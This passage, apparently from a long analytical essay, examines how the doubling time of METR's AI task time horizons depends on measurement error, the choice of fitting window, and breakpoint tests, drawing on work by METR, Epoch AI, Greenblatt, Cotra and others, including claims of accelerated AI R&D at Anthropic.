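METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for TH1.1. Some were no longer available, some had been far behind the frontier when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. METR's trend since 2019 therefore combines three old points from TH1 with newer ones from TH1.1. Two of the old points also come from substitute models. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available versions, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well, and plotted them at the original release dates. These points are among the furthest from the mean date, where an error changes the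 slope most.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An error common to all the models shifts the line without changing its slope. Many of METR's errors are of this kind, so METR is more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose the measured logarithm is (1 + k)y + c, where y is the true logarithm and c is a shift common to all the models, so that each real doubling appears as 1 + k doublings. The slope is then too steep by a factor of 1 + k, and the doubling time is too short by the same factor. For example, METR's task lengths might be correct for four-minute tasks but twice the true value for eight-and-a-half-hour tasks, which are seven doublings longer. Seven real doublings would then look like eight, and a true doubling time of four months would look like three and a half.

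Kwa and colleagues probably found a case of this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code somewhat, and they fall furthest short of contractors' actual times on the easiest problems. This makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the line too steep.

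METR's move from the TH1 suite to TH1.1 also steepened the line since 2023, cutting the doubling time from 165 days to 131, although nobody knows which suite is more accurate. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The oldest three points, which strongly influence the longer fit, were the same in both versions.

Noisy task lengths also change the slope of the line, since they mainly affect the newest models. Barry roughly estimated a 30% correction for frontier models, which amounts to half a doubling. If an error of that size built up evenly over a 24-month window, correcting it would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 4.4 months. Over a 12-month window, the correction would lengthen it to 4.8 months. Over seven years, it would lengthen a seven-month doubling time only to 7.3 months.

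Confusing the two rates over a long window takes a large error. For a true seven-month trend to look like a four-month one over two years, METR would have to overestimate the last horizon by a factor of 5.9 relative to the first. Over one year, a factor of 2.4 would be enough, which is within the range of errors that METR reports for single models.

### A reanalysis of the human times

ErnestScribbler tested how much uncertainty in the human task times affects the doubling time. The reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, accounted for failed human attempts, averages based on only a few attempts, and tasks that no human completed, and carried the uncertainty through both stages of the fit. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction.

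The contrast arises because the factor of 2.3 comes from an error common to all the human times, which raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%, so the models it affected most and least moved apart by only 0.2 doublings. Over a window in which the horizon doubles six times, that can change the slope by about 3%. A 10% error would put a four-month estimate between 3.6 and 4.4 months and a seven-month estimate between 6.3 and 7.7, so the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler could model is far too small to account for the difference between them.

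Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the true doubling time shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

This bias could plausibly change either estimate by some weeks, but it can't explain why one fit gives a doubling time of seven months and another gives four. If the people who did tasks of eight and a half hours worked twice as fast as those who did four-minute tasks, seven measured doublings would be eight on a consistent standard, and a measured doubling time of seven months would drop to 6.1. To bring it down to four months, the people on the long tasks would have to be about 38 times as fast.

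### Does the method produce the trend by itself?

All these calculations assume that a straight line on the chart reflects how AI is progressing. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 argues that the line may be largely a product of the method. The argument is that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. METR also adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier, and AI companies train for the kinds of task in the suite. In shash42's view, the exponential trend then "pops out almost tautologically".

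shash42 recovered the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed steepness of β = 0.7 for all models, without the information about which tasks each model solved. On this evidence, a model could fail the short tasks and pass the long ones and still get the same horizon.

The logistic curve sets only the height of each point, so the conclusion about the trend doesn't follow. The formula for the horizon uses task lengths and results but not release dates. Solving one more task raises the horizon by a certain amount, but whether the new point lands on the line depends on whether the model came out two months or two years after the last record. If progress had stalled in 2024, the same method would have produced a flat stretch.

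Other curves give much the same trend. In Gulyas's comparison, the isotonic fit predicted unseen data better than the logistic one, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.112 against 0.121. For the same 18 models, the doubling time was 130 days with the isotonic fit and 121 with the logistic. For 80% horizons, the isotonic fit gave the shorter time, 111 days against 121. Gulyas also calculated a measure that averages over the whole success curve, and it doubled every 130 and 128 days on the two fits. The choice of curve matters far more for single models. GPT-5's horizon is 108 minutes on the isotonic fit but 214 in METR's January estimates.

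The demonstration with overall accuracy does, however, show how much the result depends on the scale. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one second to 30 hours, they would span nearly 17 doublings, and each doubling of the horizon would correspond to about six percentage points of overall accuracy. A model series that gained six points every four months would have a four-month doubling time. On such a suite, exponential growth in the horizon would be equivalent to steady growth in accuracy. Whether the line is straight on a real suite depends partly on how many tasks METR has at each length.

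The case for measuring task length on a logarithmic scale is that it predicts how often models succeed. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across models falls by about 7.2 percentage points with each doubling of task length, with an R² of 0.83. Shash42 objected that the relationship looks good only because of the very short tasks. A reader who repeated the calculation without them got a similar slope, 7.6 points per doubling, but R² dropped to 0.51. So longer tasks are harder for AI across the whole range, but among tasks of more than a minute, length explains only about half of the variation in success.

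The point about training is harder to answer by refitting. If companies train heavily on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the models do get better at the tasks in the suite, and the line correctly shows it. But the slope would exaggerate progress on work that nobody trains for, and if this training intensified after 2023, part of the faster recent growth would be specific to these fields. In the original data, keeping only the fully private tasks and METR's very short ones gives a doubling time of roughly eight months, with very large error bars. That is some evidence against direct training on published tasks, but it doesn't exclude training on similar ones, since a public appendix describes the subject of every task in HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks.

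METR's defenders also point to exponential trends on other benchmarks. A critic of the chart replies in Transformer, an online publication about AI, that those benchmarks have many of the same faults and some are worse. The critic says that annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. This reply weakens the case for a general trend in AI ability, because agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence when they could all be wrong for the same reasons. It does less to weaken the claim that horizons on METR's own tasks have grown exponentially, because that claim depends only on METR's runs.

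## Choosing which years to include

The start date of the fit affects the doubling time far more than errors in the task lengths do. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 roughly halves it. METR published the following estimates with TH1.1 in January 2026. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them.

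| Frontier models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 17. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 matters less than the choice of years, shortening the two more recent estimates by about a fifth. Every model since 2024 is included in all three fits, so the falling doubling times in each column are not three independent pieces of evidence of a speed-up.

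METR gave no interval for the fits to data since 2024, but the scatter in the Gulyas dataset allows a rough guess. If the models METR measured are scattered around their trend line as widely as the 11 record-setters since 2024 in that dataset are around theirs, the 89-day estimate has a range of about 74 to 112 days.

The TH1.1 fits use 11 frontier models, compared with 17 for TH1. All 11 date from 2023 or later, and the long trend combines them with the three old points from TH1. The combined points follow a straight line slightly less closely than the TH1 points do. METR ran two of the newer models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on its old testing software because OpenAI was about to withdraw them. GPT-4 is the first point in every fit that starts in 2023, so the old software could slightly affect those slopes.

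This table predates METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. METR's note on the correction gives no new doubling times. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the error built up evenly over each window, removing it would lengthen all three TH1.1 estimates by roughly five days, to about 202, 137 and 93 days. Moss avoided the faulty step by fitting one model directly to the TH1.1 runs, and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. That is almost exactly METR's original 131 days, so the correction changes the estimated doubling time very little.

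### Steady averages and noisy updates

A long window gives a precise estimate of the average rate, but that estimate is useful for forecasting only if the rate has stayed the same. Suppose that the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that. In December 2025, a researcher fits a line to 15 models released on the same dates as GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the 12 record-setters in the Gulyas dataset. With the 0.8 doublings of scatter typical of that dataset, the fits would come out as follows.

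| Window | Models | Expected doubling time | Typical 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 15 | 5.7 months | 5.2 to 6.4 months |
| Since 2023 | 12 | 4.4 months | 3.5 to 5.7 months |
| Since 2024 | 11 | 4.0 months | 3.1 to 5.7 months |
| Since 2025 | 6 | 4.0 months | 1.8 months to no growth |

The fit since 2019 has the narrowest range, but it excludes the true current doubling time of four months. More accurate measurements would only narrow the range further around 5.7 months. The fit to 2025 alone is right on average, but any single estimate could be far off. In this example, the fits since 2023 and 2024 are about equally good, because the longer one is a little more precise but somewhat less accurate about the current rate.

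The long fit also changes little when the measurements of recent models are revised. The switch to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 but left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. In the long fit, GPT-4 is close to the middle of the window, where a point has almost no effect on the slope, and the changes to later models are small compared with 12 or 13 doublings of growth. The unchanged long-run figure is therefore poor evidence that the recent pace was the same on both suites.

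### The pull of GPT-2 and GPT-3

AI companies released few frontier models before 2023, so the earliest ones lie far from the mean date and strongly affect the slope. With the 15 release dates above, GPT-2 alone accounts for 42% of the sum of squared distances from that mean. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 together account for 71%, and the 12 models from the following three years account for the rest.

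GPT-2 is also hard to measure. Its horizon is two seconds, and the shortest tasks in the suite take a person one second, so the suite has few tasks at which it should mostly succeed. If its true horizon were half a second, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 180 days instead of 196, and if it were eight seconds, about 215 days. The same fourfold error in the horizon of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, would change the result by only six or seven days. A forecast for 2027 that uses the long trend therefore depends more on how GPT-2 did on very short tasks, such as picking out a file name, than on what the latest models can do.

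Moss doubts that the early models are worth including in a forecast. When Moss added METR's older data, the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve didn't fit well. METR's side replied that the older data could help distinguish between kinds of growth, since some curves that fit the recent points well looked unlikely to fit the earlier ones. But in Moss's refit, the four candidate curves still fit the combined data about equally well.

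The early models are better evidence on whether exponential growth can last for years than on its current rate. Starting the fit in 2023 removes their influence, but GPT-4 then influences the shorter fit as much as GPT-2 influences the longer one. GPT-4's horizon also lies in the flat part of the difficulty curve that Nguyen and Fithian found.

### How forecasters read the first signs of a speed-up

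The first suggestion that growth had sped up, in March 2025, was based on about six models released from 2024 onwards. In the current version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues count seven and estimate a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models. They also report that o3 lies so far above the long-run line that such a result would be very unlikely if the old trend still held (p = 0.006). This is evidence of a departure from the trend, but one high point can't show whether growth became permanently faster or the horizon jumped once.

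Kwa and colleagues excluded their very short tasks and found that the horizon grew about 20% faster between 2023 and 2025 than between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time for 2023–2025 is then roughly 170 days, which is much closer to the 2019–2025 rate than 143 days is. Their central forecast for month-long tasks is mid-2029, but the 2024–2025 trend implies a 50% chance by the end of 2027.

By July 2025, METR was using the shorter window to compare its software tasks with other fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons on those tasks had doubled about every four months since 2024. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months, so METR concluded that its software tasks were not an outlier. At the seven-month rate since 2019, progress on the software tasks would have looked slower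 than progress in all of these other fields.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, split the data by year instead. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025 just after GPT-5's release, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 to date. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but thought this could reflect a one-time bump from o3, followed by growth closer to the old pace.

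These yearly rates depend on small differences in measured horizons. Over the seven months of 2025 that Greenblatt could use, growth at the 2025 rate would produce a horizon only 36% longer than growth at the 2024 rate. METR's estimate for GPT-5 later rose by 55% just because METR changed its task suite. The rates also depend on which date is used for each model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Greenblatt used the release date, and using the announcement date would have moved some of the growth from 2025 into 2024.

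The case for a one-time bump also depends on which task suite is used. On TH1, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in 113 days, a doubling time of 204 days, close to Greenblatt's historical rate. When METR measured the same two models on TH1.1, which has more tasks, the horizon rose from 121 to 214 minutes, a doubling time of 137 days, and the apparent return to the old pace disappeared.

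Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, roughly midway between the recent rate of 135 days and the historical rate of 210 days. At that pace, the horizon would reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5, it would have reached two weeks in mid-2027 at the recent rate and in mid-2028 at the historical rate. Greenblatt saw only about a 25% chance that AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would have required a doubling time of 96 days. Five months after the forecast, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024.

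Cotra made a similar compromise on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR released TH1.1. The growth rate since 2019 implied a longest horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

Extrapolating Claude Opus 4.5's TH1 horizon to the end of 2026 gives 20 hours with METR's rate since 2019, 26 hours with the rate since 2023 and 62 hours with the rate since 2024. Cotra's median forecast corresponds to a doubling time of about 174 days, and the 80th percentile to about 132 days. METR's new central estimate for growth since 2023 was therefore at the fast end of Cotra's forecast, which already allowed for some acceleration.

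### What changes when the start date moves

The Gulyas dataset shows how sensitive a short fit can be to which models it includes. The table shows the line refitted after removing the oldest record-setting models one at a time, up to o3.

| First model in the fit | Released | Models | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 12 | 142 days | 113–190 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 11 | 123 days | 96–172 |
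| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10 | 141 days | 108–202 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 9 | 161 days | 118–255 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 8 | 198 days | 132–400 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7 | 189 days | 109–687 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 6 | 171 days | 79 to no growth |

Moving the start by five months, from April to September 2024, changes the doubling time from four months to six and a half. Yet the ranges all overlap, and a constant doubling time of 150 days would be compatible with every row. Someone who looked only at the central estimates could tell a story of acceleration followed by a slowdown that the data don't support. (These horizons come from a different success curve and give slower recent growth than METR's own, so the table is a guide to the sensitivity of the method and not to the current rate.)

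Choosing the start date before looking at the results prevents anyone from picking the row they like best. A round date such as 1 January also leaves less room for choice than one specified to the month. But a date chosen in advance can still be a poor choice. In this dataset, "since 2023" and "since 2024" differ by only one model, GPT-4. A fixed start also becomes less suitable with time. A fit since 2023 covered less than three years when METR published TH1.1, but by 2029 it would cover six and risk averaging over a change of pace, as the fit since 2019 does now.

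### Starting from a change in training

The window can also start when companies changed how they train models. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* connects a doubling time of around 3.5 months with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the new training method made growth faster, earlier models belong to a different trend and should be left out of an estimate of the current rate. A start date chosen this way is also less likely to reflect a random bend in the points, because the reason for it comes from outside the chart.

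People often notice a bend in the trend and then look for its cause. The explainer dates the faster trend to "some point in 2024", and several events that year could mark the start. Moss suggests a change of slope around o1 because it looks like a better fit to METR's original chart. Choosing a date because it fits the data does little to prevent reading too much into noise.

The start date also determines whether the fit includes a sudden gain. In the Gulyas dataset, the horizon more than tripled in the 12 weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. A fit that starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes that jump and gives a doubling time of 161 days, while one that starts with o1-preview excludes it and gives 198 days. If reasoning brought a one-time jump, the later start is better for forecasting because the jump won't recur. If the jump began a period of faster growth, the later start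 discards some of the best evidence for it.

### Moving windows and fading weights

A moving window uses only the most recent models, for example the last six record-setters, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Unlike a fixed start, it can't go out of date, but with so few models its estimate changes too much to be useful. In the Gulyas dataset, a six-model window gives a doubling time of 83 days when o3 comes out in April 2025 and 157 days when GPT-5 comes out in August. It reaches 304 days with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, then falls to 255 days with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and 171 days with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The fall from 304 to 171 took 23 days, which is too short a time for the real pace of AI progress to have nearly doubled.

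Part of the problem is the abrupt cutoff. A model keeps its full weight until it leaves the window, and by then it is at the very end, where it has a large effect on the slope. Weighted least squares can instead reduce each model's influence gradually. With all 12 models, the doubling time is 142 days with equal weights, 138 days if a model's weight halves with each year of age, and 141 days if it halves every six months. These estimates vary far less than those from the six-model windows, although they use the same horizons.

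The analyst still has to choose how quickly the weights fade, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a window. Slow fading keeps the old pace in the estimate long after the pace has changed, while fast fading leaves only a few models with much influence. With a six-month half-life, the 12 models carry about as much information as seven with equal weights. The close agreement between the three estimates is partly luck, since low horizons in spring 2024 and high ones later that year pull the slope in opposite directions. Still, fading weights are a sensible choice when the rate may be drifting and nobody knows when the drift began. They work less well after a sudden change, because models from before the change still affect the estimate.

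### Publishing several estimates

METR's table is more transparent because it gives results for several windows. Readers can see that the estimate depends on the start date, and METR can't hide an inconvenient result. A fuller table would give the doubling time and its interval for every start date, as the table for the Gulyas dataset does. That would show whether a fast rate since 2024 persists when the fit starts a few months earlier or later.

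Reporting estimates for several time windows still doesn't tell a forecaster which rate to use. The estimates share most of their models, so averaging them, or counting how many show a fast rate, implicitly gives the newest models extra weight. Readers may also remember only the most striking number. In METR's table, that is the 89-day doubling time since 2024, one of the estimates for which METR gave no interval.

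## Testing whether the trend changed speed

Different start dates would give different doubling times even if the points were scattered around a single straight trend. A more direct test of whether growth sped up is to fit both one line and two lines to the same data, then check whether the two lines fit better by more than chance would explain.

### One line or two

The standard tool is a *piecewise fit*, here two straight lines that meet at a *breakpoint*:

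y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

In this formula, y is the logarithm of the horizon, t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterwards, and c measures the change in speed. Since τ is unknown, the fitting procedure tries many dates, finds the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals (RSS).

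Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero gives the single line back. The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, therefore charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points and k the number of parameters, and the fit with the lower BIC is preferred. A single line has two parameters and the piecewise fit has four (a, b, c and τ). BIC therefore favors the piecewise fit only if n ln(RSS₂/RSS₁) + 2 ln n is below zero, which means that RSS₂/RSS₁ must be smaller than n^(−2/n). With 12 points, that limit is 0.66, so the piecewise fit must reduce the squared error by at least 34%. The required reduction is 28% with 17 points and 20% with 30 points.

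The 12 record-setting models in the Gulyas dataset don't meet this standard. Replacing the single line with the best pair of lines lowers the RSS by 21%, from 6.6 to 5.2, but raises the BIC from −2.2 to −0.1. By BIC, the single line is still the better model, even though the doubling time drops from 259 days to 123 with the bend at GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024. The date of the bend is also arbitrary, because GPT-4 is the only model before it. The first line can always pass exactly through that one point, so every breakpoint between March 2023 and April 2024 fits equally well.

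With so few points, though, a non-significant result is weak evidence against a change. Suppose, in the earlier example of 12 evenly spaced models over 24 months with 0.6 doublings of scatter, that the doubling time falls from seven months to four halfway through. The slope rises by 0.107 doublings per month, and the standard error of that change is 0.093. Even a test for a change at exactly the right date would miss it about four times in five.

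### The cost of searching for the date

Trying many dates makes a false break easier to find. Noise nearly always makes some stretch of the data look steeper than the rest, and searching over dates picks out the one where the contrast is greatest. The usual theory for deciding whether to add a parameter also doesn't apply, because the breakpoint doesn't exist if the trend never changed. Robert Davies described this problem in a 1977 paper in *Biometrika*.

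In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews calculated how much stronger the evidence for a change must be when the analyst uses the data to choose its date. When testing for a change in one coefficient at a date fixed in advance, the test statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of the data for the best date, the threshold rises to nearly 9, a value that noise would exceed only about 0.3% of the time at a single fixed date. These figures are for large samples without a trend. The adjustment should be smaller for a bend in a trend line, because bends at neighbouring dates produce almost the same curve, but it is still needed.

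The BIC counts the break date τ as one ordinary parameter, which probably penalizes the search for that date too little. With 12 points and no real change in the trend, adding a break at a date fixed in advance would reduce the squared error by at least 34% about 6% of the time. If searching for the date is equivalent to two or three independent attempts, the rate rises to between 12% and 17%. A slightly better BIC is therefore weak evidence of a break.

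### A bend in spring 2024

A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong fitted METR's frontier models with one line and then with two, and the two-line fit had the lower BIC. To check whether a few models were responsible for this result, the author removed a random 20% of the points and refitted both versions, several thousand times. The median breakpoint was late April 2024, and half of the estimates fell between late February and early May. The 95th percentile was mid-May 2024, but the 5th was the start of 2023.

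This range looks more precise than it is, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their points. For an ordinary estimate such as an average, the spread across datasets that each drop a random fifth of the data is only about half the true standard error. The range is also lopsided because there were few frontier models in 2023, so the bend can move a year earlier without making the fit much worse.

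Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, ran a fuller version of the test on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Steady progress appears as a straight line on this scale. The analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. Epoch AI tried 5,000 breakpoints, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of almost 90%.

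The BIC fell from 50.4 for one line to 47.0 for two. That implies a drop in squared error of about 42%, well beyond the 28% needed to favor two lines with 17 data points. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. So the evidence for some change is fairly good, but its size and date are uncertain. Resampling also doesn't answer Davies's objection, because it measures how much the result depends on particular models, not how often a search would find such a bend in a straight but noisy trend. Answering the objection would require simulating data from the single line and repeating the full search on each simulated set.

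The slower early pace is uncertain. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by about four points a year, half the fitted rate. The fitted line is steeper because the fit also includes much lower scores from the three months before March 2022. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 have very wide uncertainty intervals, although it found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

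For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, 40%, and a later date, October 2024. A 40% faster slope would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, so this result supports a speed-up, but not the full change from seven months to four. The LessWrong reanalysis also used METR's horizons but dated the change about half a year earlier, which suggests that the details of the analysis can shift the date by months.

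The ECI result is evidence against attributing the bend in METR's series to the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty. The ECI also bends, even though it does not measure tasks by human time.

### Why the bend comes before the reasoning models

Both spring dates fall before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, so they fit poorly with the most popular explanation, that reasoning models sped up the trend. The LessWrong reanalysis notes this mismatch and adds that several models without this kind of reasoning already seemed to be on the faster trend.

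The mismatch could come from the shape of the fit. This kind of piecewise fit makes its two lines meet at the breakpoint, so it can't represent a *level shift*, a one-time jump. If capability jumped in September 2024 and then also grew faster, the second line would start above the first, and the two could only meet at an earlier date. In Epoch AI's more recent data, lines fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out and meet seven months before it, in early February 2024. A continuous fit could easily place the breakpoint in spring 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

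At a reader's suggestion, the reanalysis's author fitted one line to models with chain-of-thought reasoning and another to models without it. The result looked like good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the change in speed. The author added that AI companies may have begun spending heavily at the same time on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct results.

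### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared a wider set of shapes by how well they predicted later models. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
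- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a piecewise fit with at most one breakpoint, which the BIC could reject
- five smooth curves that can steepen over time: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

An exponential in the logarithm of the horizon is a very steep curve, since the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

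Epoch AI compared the curves using a *hold-out test*. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later AI models, then added one more observation to the training data and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first training set ended in January 2024. The main score was the average error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. This method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that bends to fit noise will usually predict badly.

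On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The broad conclusions held under four ways of choosing the data. One kept only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in the days between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

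Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time or a tenth of the daily data, and kept every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several steepening curves also performed well on each of the three measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. The test rests on less data than the number of repetitions suggests. The line for reasoning models can't be fitted until the training data include some of these models, so its advantage comes from predictions made after September 2024. The study was done in April 2026, which left room for only three non-overlapping six-month periods.

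WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where companies can train most intensively because a computer can check the answers. If this explains the difference, the speed-up is real but narrower than the ECI's name implies. Alternatively, the test may have been too weak to detect an acceleration, since WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

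In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two ECI lines with newer models. Scores rose by about six points a year across ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year across 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI classifies models partly by date, counting every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The comparison would therefore also include the effects of anything else that changed in early 2025.

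The best evidence for a jump comes from the months when companies released models both with and without reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its last large model without built-in reasoning, on 27 February 2025, and it scored 137.6. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8 with reasoning. Because the two models came out in the same week, a general trend over time can't explain the 4.2-point gap. That is about eight months of progress at the older pace of six points a year.

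### What each shape predicts

Suppose the best model measured today has a horizon of 16 hours. The table compares five trend shapes that could have produced that measurement. In the top row, the trend doubles every seven months and the model's horizon is twice the trend's value by luck. In the other rows, the model is on the trend.

| Shape | Trend today | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
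| One line: the horizon has doubled every 7 months throughout | 8 hours | 14 hours | 26 hours |
| Level shift: a past jump, then a doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 29 hours | 52 hours |
| Temporary speed-up: 4-month doublings for six more months, then 7-month | 16 hours | 45 hours | 82 hours |
| Break: a doubling every 4 months from now on | 16 hours | 45 hours | 128 hours |
| Steepening curve: the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3 over the year | 16 hours | 49 hours | 181 hours |

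After a year, the level shift and the break differ by 1.3 doublings, which is more than the typical scatter of a single model. The break and the steepening curve are much harder to tell apart. They differ by less than 10% after six months and by half a doubling after 12, and one model with an unusually high or low result could hide either gap.

The argument that the speed-up is temporary is based on how companies spend computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, written soon after METR released TH1.1, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A company can increase the computing it uses for reinforcement learning far faster than its total computing when that share is small, but once the share is large, the two have to grow together.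 This is a sensible reason to expect a slowdown, but the ECI shows no sign of one up to June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the last model in Epoch AI's September fit, was half a point above the line for reasoning models.

The argument for a steepening curve is that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Developing new methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because each new improvement is harder to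 find than the last.

On this argument, the trend would not naturally settle into a straight line at a faster slope. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing to hold the new pace. If it grows faster than that, the curve steepens, and Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If it grows more slowly, progress slows. The calculation uses a very simple model of research, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

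### Anthropic since October 2025

The largest recent claim of a change in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concerns a single company. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

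The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

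Anthropic's earlier figures show how much the measured speed-up can depend on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the company's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Moving the breakpoint by a little over two months more than doubled the measured speed-up because the second line then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which had gained about eight points on Opus 4.6 in two months. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

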